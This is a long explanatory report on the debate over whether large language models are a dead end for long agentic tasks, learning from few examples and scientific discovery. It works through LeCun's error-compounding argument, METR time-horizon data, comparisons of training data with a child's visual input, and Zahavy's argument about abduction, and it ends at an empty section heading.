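# Are large language models a dead end for long tasks, learning from few examples and scientific discovery?

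## The claim, its authors and the systems it is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then usually train further by trial and error. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and the AI industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in improving them. Some prominent researchers think LLMs are a dead end. In their view, LLMs are useful but cannot become reliable agents on long tasks, learn something new from a few examples as a person does, or do original science. Other researchers, many at the companies that build the models, see no sign of a limit.

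The two camps often have different systems in mind when they say "LLM", so it helps to start with what the systems do.

### From next-token prediction to agents

An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To produce text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This makes the model autoregressive: each token depends on everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is a product of one-step probabilities,

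P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The first stage of training, pretraining, runs the network over human writing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an estimate of roughly 30 trillion words for one model, which would take a person half a million years to read. At each position, the training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to lower the loss −log P(actual next token). This loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, not whether the text is true or whether the model succeeds at a task. But a network that can do arithmetic will predict the text after an equals sign better than one that can't, so predicting text well can require considerable ability.

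Reinforcement learning comes next, and its objective is different. Developers give the model verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check quickly and reliably, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. The model generates many attempts, the checker scores each one, and the algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. If y is an attempt and R(y) its score, training now maximises the average of R(y) over attempts that the model itself generated. There is no human text to copy at this stage. (Developers also use human ratings as the score, mostly to make answers more helpful.)

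Models trained this way write out long stretches of working before they answer. They try an approach, flag an error in it and start again. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the working serves as scratch paper.

An agent is an LLM run in a loop. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the bug report and a list of permitted commands into the model's context, which is the text it can read at that moment. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the harness runs it and appends the file's contents to the context. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests, and the harness appends the results. The loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or something else stops it. A long task produces more text than the context can hold, so harnesses also store notes and summaries and add them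 back to the context later.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training ends. The model can still pick up a task from material in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. But after a week's work on a company's code, whatever it has learned is only in its context or in saved notes, and is lost if they are. This differs from continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. Much of the dispute about learning is over whether notes can substitute for continual learning.

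### Three claims, each with three meanings

The dead-end claim has three parts, and someone could accept one and reject the others. The first is that an LLM agent will eventually go wrong on a task with many steps, because errors accumulate and LLMs do not plan. The second is that a model needs vast amounts of data to learn what a person learns from a few examples, and that it cannot retain what it learns while working. The third, about science, is that a model recombines what people already know and cannot come up with a new idea or recognise a good one.

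"Dead end" is ambiguous too. It can mean that LLMs cannot do the thing (the impossibility reading), that they can do it only at an impractical cost (the cost reading), or that another design will overtake them (the replacement reading). A single clear success refutes the impossibility reading for that kind of task, but it bears on the cost reading only if we know what the success cost. It is only weak evidence against the replacement reading, which is a forecast about rival designs. Piston-engined airliners, for example, were still improving when jets replaced them.

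### The critics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the broadest version of the claim. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which is developing a rival design. In a *New York Times* interview of January 2026, which DT Next reprinted as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching into a dead end*, he said that LLMs "are not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence". He said that a system can plan if it can predict the results of its own actions, and that LLMs "absolutely cannot do that". He also argued that their mistakes pile up as tasks get more complex. Together, these points amount to a claim that LLMs cannot do long tasks.

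In an April lecture, which Brown University described in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he explained what he thinks is missing: a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. He said that "almost none" of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence is "complete BS". "Almost none" is a weaker claim than "absolutely cannot". In Seoul in October, he said that LLMs do not *reliably* predict consequences, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). That wording is a newspaper's summary, so it is weak evidence that he has retreated from his earlier claim.

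On the same visit to Seoul, LeCun conceded that today's AI does more than replay knowledge people have already accumulated in two fields, mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a large exception, because LLMs have done most of their impressive work in those fields. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his reason: next-word prediction does very well on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most of the real world is much harder to predict. The article also reports his version of the claim about learning from few examples, which is that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a fully self-driving car.

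LeCun's most recent statement, read literally, is narrower still. He said in an interview that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as IT之家 reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Leading models already take in images as well as text, and learn from reinforcement as well as prediction. He plainly means to criticize those models too, but his wording doesn't cover them.

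Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, starts his argument with how they generalise. He told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that LLMs approximate the function of how people use language, but "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". His example is an experiment he published in 1998, in which he trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers in binary. They could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. He thinks today's far larger networks have the same weakness on inputs unlike their training data, and he proposes combining them with classical AI, the older tradition of explicit symbols and rules. His view mostly fits the replacement reading, with a hybrid system taking the place of LLMs alone.

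After OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind them might be a legitimate step toward general intelligence, or might equally be a clever use of a proof checker, with no generality. He complained, fairly, that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026), and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else. He no longer denies that a system containing an LLM can produce such a proof, but he does deny that the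 LLM deserves most of the credit and that the method will generalize.

Richard Sutton's objection is the most fundamental of the three. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it. In the September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that LLMs are "about mimicking people" and not about working out what to do. He argued that a learner needs a goal, because without one no action is better or worse than another and there is nothing to learn from. An LLM in conversation, he said, gets no signal about what it should have said. He also said that an LLM does not predict in his sense of the word, because it will answer if asked what a user will say next, but does not change if the user says something else.

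Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster interviewing Sutton, objected that models do change course within a context, for instance when they abandon a bad approach to a maths problem. Sutton was not persuaded, as he thinks that what an agent learns on the job should go into its weights and that the world is too big for anyone to put in all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

Patel then asked a question central to the dispute: why not start with an LLM and add learning from experience? Sutton granted that nothing in principle makes this a bad plan, but he objected on historical grounds. Researchers who start from human knowledge, he argued, get locked into it and then "get their lunch eaten by the methods that are truly scalable". His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the general argument. Sutton is predicting that other methods will replace this approach, and he does not claim to have shown that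 it can't work. He also treated mathematics as a separate case, well before LeCun did in Seoul. He said that proof is closer to computation and that a model can have a goal there.

Sutton still held this view in July 2026, when he said in Shanghai that learning from human data has reached its limit and cannot generate new knowledge, as 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. He does count LLMs as part of intelligence, roughly a quarter of it according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The summary also says that his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. That target implies that LLMs also use too many resources, since no frontier LLM comes close to it.

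### Those who expect LLMs to keep improving

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite case in a public debate with LeCun in late 2025. According to The Decoder, he compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule, leaving more offspring, produced complicated organisms at sufficient scale. A simple training objective therefore does not imply a simple result. As evidence, he said that models solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found pathways for mathematics inside the networks that nobody programmed. He saw no sign of saturation. The evolution analogy counters the argument that mere prediction *must* be shallow, but it gives no reason to think that prediction will reach any particular ability. Olympiad problems also fall within the exception that LeCun and Sutton either already made or have since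 made.

In the DT Next article, Rayan Krishnan, who runs the model-testing company Vals AI, addressed how mistakes accumulate. He said that models do make mistakes but can try many options before settling on an answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that LLMs are no path to true intelligence, but he finds them increasingly useful for coding and points out that LeCun's alternative is unproven. Patel himself thinks that learning from experience could be built on an LLM.

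Several of these people have a financial or career stake in the answer. LeCun and Sutton run companies pursuing other designs, and Brown works for a company that sells LLMs. This is a reason to weigh their arguments more than their standing. Some people who haven't founded rival companies doubt LLMs too. Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, has written that LLMs lack the creative leap of human genius, according to IT之家.

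### What counts as an LLM

In a June 2026 talk on creativity, Sutton said that discovery requires generating options, testing them and keeping what works (variation, evaluation and selective retention). Ordinary generative AI generates options but has no way to test them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". He also named systems that *are* "capable of true creativity and true discovery". The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists Claude Code among them, along with the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Claude Code is an LLM in a harness that can run programs and tests, and most people would call it an LLM agent. Whether Sutton's criticism applies to LLMs therefore depends on whether the term includes such agents.

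Marcus credits the Riemann proof to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, the language in which a computer checked the proof, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote for Lean. All three mattered, but he overstates Lean's role when he calls it a "symbolic AI solving system". Lean can fill small gaps in a proof automatically, but it mainly checks proofs that a person or another system has written.

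If critics credit the added parts of a combined system for every success and blame the LLM for every failure, no result could ever count against the dead-end claim. It is just as wrong for defenders to cite a proof found with reinforcement learning, a checker and a skilled mathematician as evidence that predicting text is enough.

From here on, this report counts a system as an LLM if the part that proposes the steps is a network first trained to predict the next token. The system still counts if it also uses reinforcement learning, image input, tools, a harness or a proof checker. Claude Code therefore counts, but AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not, because neither uses a language model to propose anything. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system and another of Sutton's examples, is a borderline case because its proposer began as a language model but the system also relies heavily on a separate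 search procedure.

The success of such a system is evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot do the task, but it doesn't show that pretraining on text would have been enough, a view that hardly anyone building these systems now defends. Where a person steered the work, the result is evidence about the person and the model together, so how much they steered has to be established in each case. Similarly, if an agent fails in one harness and the same model succeeds in a better one, the failure showed a limit of the first harness.

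The convention favors LLMs. Sutton could accept every success that counts under it without changing his mind, because he objects to systems that only imitate and to weights that stop changing. But the companies LeCun accuses of heading for a dead end are building the combined systems, so the claim has to be judged on those systems.

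## The argument that errors compound over long tasks

LeCun's claim that the mistakes of LLMs pile up is based on a calculation he has presented in nearly the same form since 2023. It appears to prove that a model producing one token at a time must eventually fail. The algebra is correct, but whether it describes a real agent depends on what counts as an error and what happens after one.

### The formula

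In a Twitter thread, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun defined e as the probability that a token leaves the tree of "correct" answers. The first token is then right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent of one another, the first two tokens are both right with probability (1 − e)². And if an answer that has gone wrong never comes right again, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

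P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. An answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 4 times in 100,000. Cutting e to 0.001 raises the 1,000-token answer's chance of being correct to 37%, but an answer of 10,000 tokens is still almost never correct. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he thinks only a model that isn't autoregressive could remove the problem. On a slide from his September 2025 seminar at New York University, he still called it "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

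A step needn't be a token. It could be a command that an agent runs, in which case 1 − e is the agent's step accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with a chosen probability of success s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − e).

For 50% success, this gives 69 steps at 99% step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic about the algebra that LeCun finds discouraging, because progress that looks slow on short tests can mean fast progress on long tasks.

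The formula implies that success becomes practically impossible on long enough tasks if the error rate stays fixed above zero, but also that a model can complete a task of any given length if its error rate is low enough. For example, a 50% chance of completing a million steps requires e to be below about 7 in 10 million. The formula therefore supports reading "dead end" as "too expensive" much better than as "impossible", and the question becomes how expensive it is to keep lowering e.

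In a draft post, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), the Stanford researcher Brando Miranda suspects that the leading labs used more data, computing power and training to lower the error rate until models could complete tasks as long as users need. His evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise almost every step, and by 2026 tasks with many steps were routine, though the basic architecture had not changed. Better harnesses could explain part of that improvement.

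The length of task an agent can complete depends on the required reliability as much as on its accuracy per step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step can do 69 steps if it only has to succeed half the time, but just one step if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so testing the formula on them requires another unit of length. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured length by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had given models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long they took people. Kwa and colleagues (2025) used these results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a given probability.

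Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

which is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The other horizons follow too. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only 1/69 of it. An agent that does one-hour tasks half the time would do 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 52-second tasks 99% of the time.

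Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 expected under a constant failure rate. Ord attributed the difference to noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

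People didn't fit the curve. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed 6% of those that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

### Why Ord changed his mind

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. For every model, k was below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives typical values of about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people.

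For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success, and k = 0.6 gives 20%. But the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to less than 1/1,000. The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, and k = 0.6 implies about a minute and a half.

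Neither number deserves much trust. METR's curve fits slightly better than Ord's new one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The failure rate can seem to fall over longer tasks just because some tasks are harder than others, so the curves can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict under 4% success at ten hours, but the agent actually completes 25% of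 ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy ones.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. This condition holds for 19 of the 20 models Zhao examined in METR's newer data. So the later data are evidence against Ord's single failure rate for all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

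Repeated attempts at the same task show that much of what looks like accumulated bad luck is a difference between tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it can't. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

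Zhao also used the agreement between attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no evidence that it falls. The rate seemed to rise for nine of ten leading models, as it would if errors compounded, but not for any of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The estimate also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, and that assumption failed when Zhao tested it separately.

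### Does the error rate stay constant?

LeCun has never hidden the independence assumption. In a March 2024 interview, available in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called it "a very strong assumption". He could in fact do without it. Whatever the dependence between steps, the chance of getting all n right is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

where eₜ is the chance of going wrong at step t after getting every earlier step right. If these chances never fall below some fixed amount, success still declines at least exponentially. If they shrink fast enough, it doesn't.

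In an extreme case, suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate per token is 10%, so a formula that assumes independent errors gives it essentially no chance of a correct 1,000-token answer. Yet it gets 90% of them right, because it can only go wrong at the start, when it interprets the question.

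Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text is a milder version of this. A few key tokens carry the risk, such as a factual claim or a choice of method, and the surrounding text largely determines the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

with e_non close to zero. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. Take 1,000 tokens, of which 90 are key with an error rate of 1%, and let the rest be perfect. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.004% to 40%.

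That only slows the decline. If 9% of tokens are always key, then 10,000 tokens contain 900 of them and the chance of success is about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues escape exponential decline only by assuming, without measuring it, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark. The assumption is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, but when an agent is debugging a large system and each fix exposes a new problem, the number of key tokens could well grow in proportion to the length of the text.

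Errors can also become more frequent as a task gets longer, even in its early steps. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. The biggest cause in both was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. These were small models doing artificial calculations without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents.

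When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to the short-task level. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decline from the assumptions that every step adds some uncertainty and that the model's internal state has limited precision. Yet the same analysis also shows that splitting the work into segments with resets suppresses the accumulation of uncertainty. Harnesses that clear the context and continue from notes do roughly that.

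### Repairing errors

The assumption that errors are permanent matters more than the assumption that they are independent, and it is false for much of what LLMs do. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this objection in 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. As Arbuzov and colleagues recount it, a model that reasons step by step can write something wrong and then revise it. The chance of a wrong answer can therefore fall after rising, whereas under LeCun's formula it can only rise.

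LeCun could defend the argument by counting a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. Errors would then be permanent by definition, and a wrong line that the model later retracts wouldn't count as one. But e would then measure only fatal errors, and we couldn't estimate it by counting the mistakes in a transcript. A figure like 1% per token, which is common in illustrations of the argument, would have no evidence to support it.

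A correct result rarely requires every token to be correct. A proof can be worded in many valid ways, and a model can try three approaches that fail before it finds one that works. When an agent writes software, only the final code has to pass the tests, so earlier versions can contain bugs.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent on track goes off with probability e, and an agent off track gets back with probability r. Suppose that e = 0.01 and r = 0.2. On average the agent works for 100 steps before an error and then takes 5 steps to repair it, so in the long run it is on track for 100 steps out of every 105. In general, moves in the two directions balance when

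(share on track) × e = (share off track) × r,

which makes the long-run share on track r/(r + e), here 0.2/0.21, or about 95%.

| Steps | On track if errors are permanent | On track if r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

The error rate is the same in both columns. An agent that stopped at an arbitrary moment would have a 95% chance of being on track however long the task was. One that could test its work would do better, because it could keep working until the tests passed.

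Miranda suggests checking whether this model or LeCun's better describes an LLM working with a proof checker, but he reports no data. The numbers above are an illustration, and the real value of r will depend on the model and the task. Pretraining is a poor way to raise r, because a model trained on human writing sees few examples of its own kinds of mistake followed by a correction. One error can therefore leave it in a situation unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, including its errors, and rewards attempts that recover. Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that the later one more often adapted instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. However, Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer without first writing out their working tend to make more errors once the context contains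 earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning.

Trying each step several times and taking the majority answer also helps. If a model has a 1% error rate per step and its errors are independent between attempts, a majority vote of three lowers the rate to about 0.03%. This raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the computation. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, for example because it lacks a fact.

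LeCun wants a redesign that avoids committing to one token at a time. In the 2024 interview he described a system that scores whole candidate answers, searches for the best-scoring one, and only then puts it into words. Miranda points out that Lean, the proof-checking language, already evaluates a whole proof. An LLM that writes proofs, submits them to Lean and tries again is still autoregressive, but it no longer has to get everything right the first time.

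### Errors that nobody can repair

Suppose that one error in a hundred can't be repaired. In the example above, fatal errors then occur about once in 10,000 steps, and half of all attempts hit one within about 7,000 steps. The chance of success still declines exponentially with the length of the task, but the horizon is roughly a hundred times longer than if every error were fatal. None of the replies refutes LeCun's point that an agent will fail at a long enough task if its rate of fatal errors doesn't fall.

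Some errors are fatal because they can't be undone, even if the agent notices them at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database or paying the wrong supplier. Others are fatal because nobody notices them. The repair rate r is the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance of then fixing it, so it is zero for a misread instruction that no later test exposes, however good the agent is at fixing errors. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled most where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information for themselves. A reset doesn't remove an unnoticed error if the agent restarts from notes that contain it. Zhao's restarted chains avoided this problem because they began from a value known to be correct.

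The formula does not depend on token prediction, so it applies equally to a person, or to a robot with the world model that LeCun proposes, if either makes fatal errors at a steady rate. A good world model might lower that rate by letting an agent predict, before it runs a command, that the command will destroy the data. But then LeCun's case depends on his other claim, that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

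## Arguments about data, learning and the origin of new ideas

LeCun thinks LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions because they learn mainly from text, and text contains too little about the physical world. He supports this by comparing a model's training data with what a small child sees.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, LeCun said in the interview that IT之家 reported on 30 November. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes (MB) to the brain every second. He put each total at roughly 100 terabytes (TB):

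text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 TB

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but his inputs have changed a lot. In an older version, reproduced by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the optic nerves carried 20 MB a second, and the child received 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun now uses a tenth of that data rate and a larger training set, so the child receives less than twice as much. His conclusion hasn't changed, which suggests that it never depended on the ratio.

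By other counts, the model receives more data than the child. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) estimates that 474 kilobits of information reach the brain each second, but acknowledges that this is speculative. At that rate, the brain would receive 3.4 TB over 16,000 hours. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words in four years, a figure that *AI Learning Efficiency* calls ludicrously high.

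| What is counted | Child by age four | LLM | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw signal from the eyes, and stored text | 115 TB | 60–90 TB | Child has 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |
| Estimated information from the senses, and stored text | 3.4 TB | 60–90 TB | LLM has about 18 to 26 times as much |
| Words | At most 105 million | At least 15 trillion | LLM has over 140,000 times as much |

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of television static takes up as much storage as an hour of a street scene, but nobody learns anything from the static. In Le's notes, LeCun replies that video is redundant and that a system learning by prediction needs redundancy. He is right that such a system can only learn where one part of the data helps to predict another. But a second minute of staring at the same wall is redundant too, and it adds almost nothing, so the total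 still doesn't measure how much a child learned. People born blind get none of the 115 TB and still have human-level intelligence. LeCun could answer that they learn about the world by touching it and moving through it, but then the capacity of the optic nerve is irrelevant.

The comparison also weakens his claim about learning from few examples. By his own figures, a 17-year-old who learns to drive in a few hours has already taken in nearly 500 TB of video. A fair comparison would give that teenager and a pretrained model a few examples each of something new.

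Developers can turn images, sound and video into tokens, so an autoregressive model can learn from more than text. LeCun doesn't think training such a model on video would fix its limitations, even though video would solve a shortage of data. He argued in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that a model that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average because too much of the detail is unpredictable. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change, ignoring unpredictable details.

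Predicted images blur when a model must give a single best guess. If a ball might roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average error is a blurred mix of the two outcomes. A model that gives each outcome a probability can pick one and draw it sharply. It may still waste capacity on details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves and ripples, which is the stronger part of LeCun's objection. That part concerns what models predict, so counting bytes of data can't show whether he is right.

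### Learning with fixed weights

Sutton objects that an LLM has no goal in the world and doesn't learn from what happens to it. Training on more video would not satisfy him, because a recording doesn't react to what the learner does.

The argument about goals holds for pretraining and for much ordinary conversation, where the model gets no feedback on whether its answer was good. It is much weaker for an agent fixing a bug, because reinforcement learning has already trained the model to make tests pass, and test results during the task show whether it has succeeded.

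A model's weights stay fixed while an agent works, but the agent can still learn from what enters its context. Suppose a command fails because a company's server requires an unusual setting. The agent reads the error message, finds the setting and uses it from then on. If it saves a note, it can use the setting again next month.

But notes hold only what the agent noticed and could put into words, and a person can read many books on tennis without learning to play. The model must also reread its notes each time it needs them, whereas knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the context. A year of experience won't fit in the context, so the system has to select what to keep, and a mistaken note can mislead the model in every later session. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn well from its context when a task is unlike anything it has seen. The games of ARC-AGI-3 were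 designed to test this kind of learning.

Continual-learning methods change the weights instead. A long-standing problem is that adjusting weights to fit new examples can make a model forget what it learned before. To limit this, developers can mix old data with the new, or leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, learned while working on a problem by generating variations of it and training itself to solve them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, calls this test-time reinforcement learning. It shows that a system can keep learning after it goes into use. But AlphaProof had a proof checker to score every attempt, and most tasks have no comparable way to check answers.

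Companies also have reason to keep weights fixed after release, because their pre-release tests would mean less if each customer's copy then changed in its own way. They can instead train the next model on records of the last one's work, but that takes months, and the agent that did the work doesn't benefit in the meantime.

None of this shows that fixed weights prevent learning on the job. Sutton's argument is stronger as a prediction that notes will hold too little and be too awkward to use for work that takes months to learn, and that a system that keeps updating its weights will do better.

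### Einstein's jump

Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof, thinks that science requires a kind of inference LLMs lack, called abduction. He borrows a classification of inference from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. If every bean in the bag is white and a handful came from the bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If we draw many handfuls and all are white, we can conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If we know the bag holds white beans and find white beans on the table beside it, we might guess by abduction that they came from the bag. Zahavy extends the term to proposing a new rule, which is much harder than applying a known rule to a new case.

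His case study is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) discusses a 1952 letter in which Einstein sketched how he thought science works. In his account, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, since no logical path leads there, then deduces statements from the axioms and checks them against experience.

Zahavy argues by elimination. He says induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

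Zahavy argues that deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply them. But he thinks an LLM given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even have caught an error that delayed it by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but wrongly rejected them.

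Einstein said the happiest thought of his life was that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a closed box accelerating through empty space, dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this idea by imagining the physical sensations, and that LLMs can't do the same because they have only words about falling. He proposes training AI systems in simulated worlds where they can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable, and see what follows.

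The elimination is incomplete. Zahavy says that Einstein was responding to a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly across space, which the newer theory of electromagnetism did not allow. He also thinks an AI could detect such conflicts. So there was an error signal, though not in the measurements, and a system rewarded for reconciling theories could have used it. Zahavy answers that the theory became more complicated before it became simpler, so a system rewarded for simplicity would have added a planet instead. That is a good objection to a system that must improve at every step, but not to one that can continue through many steps without improvement.

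### Does the jump need a body?

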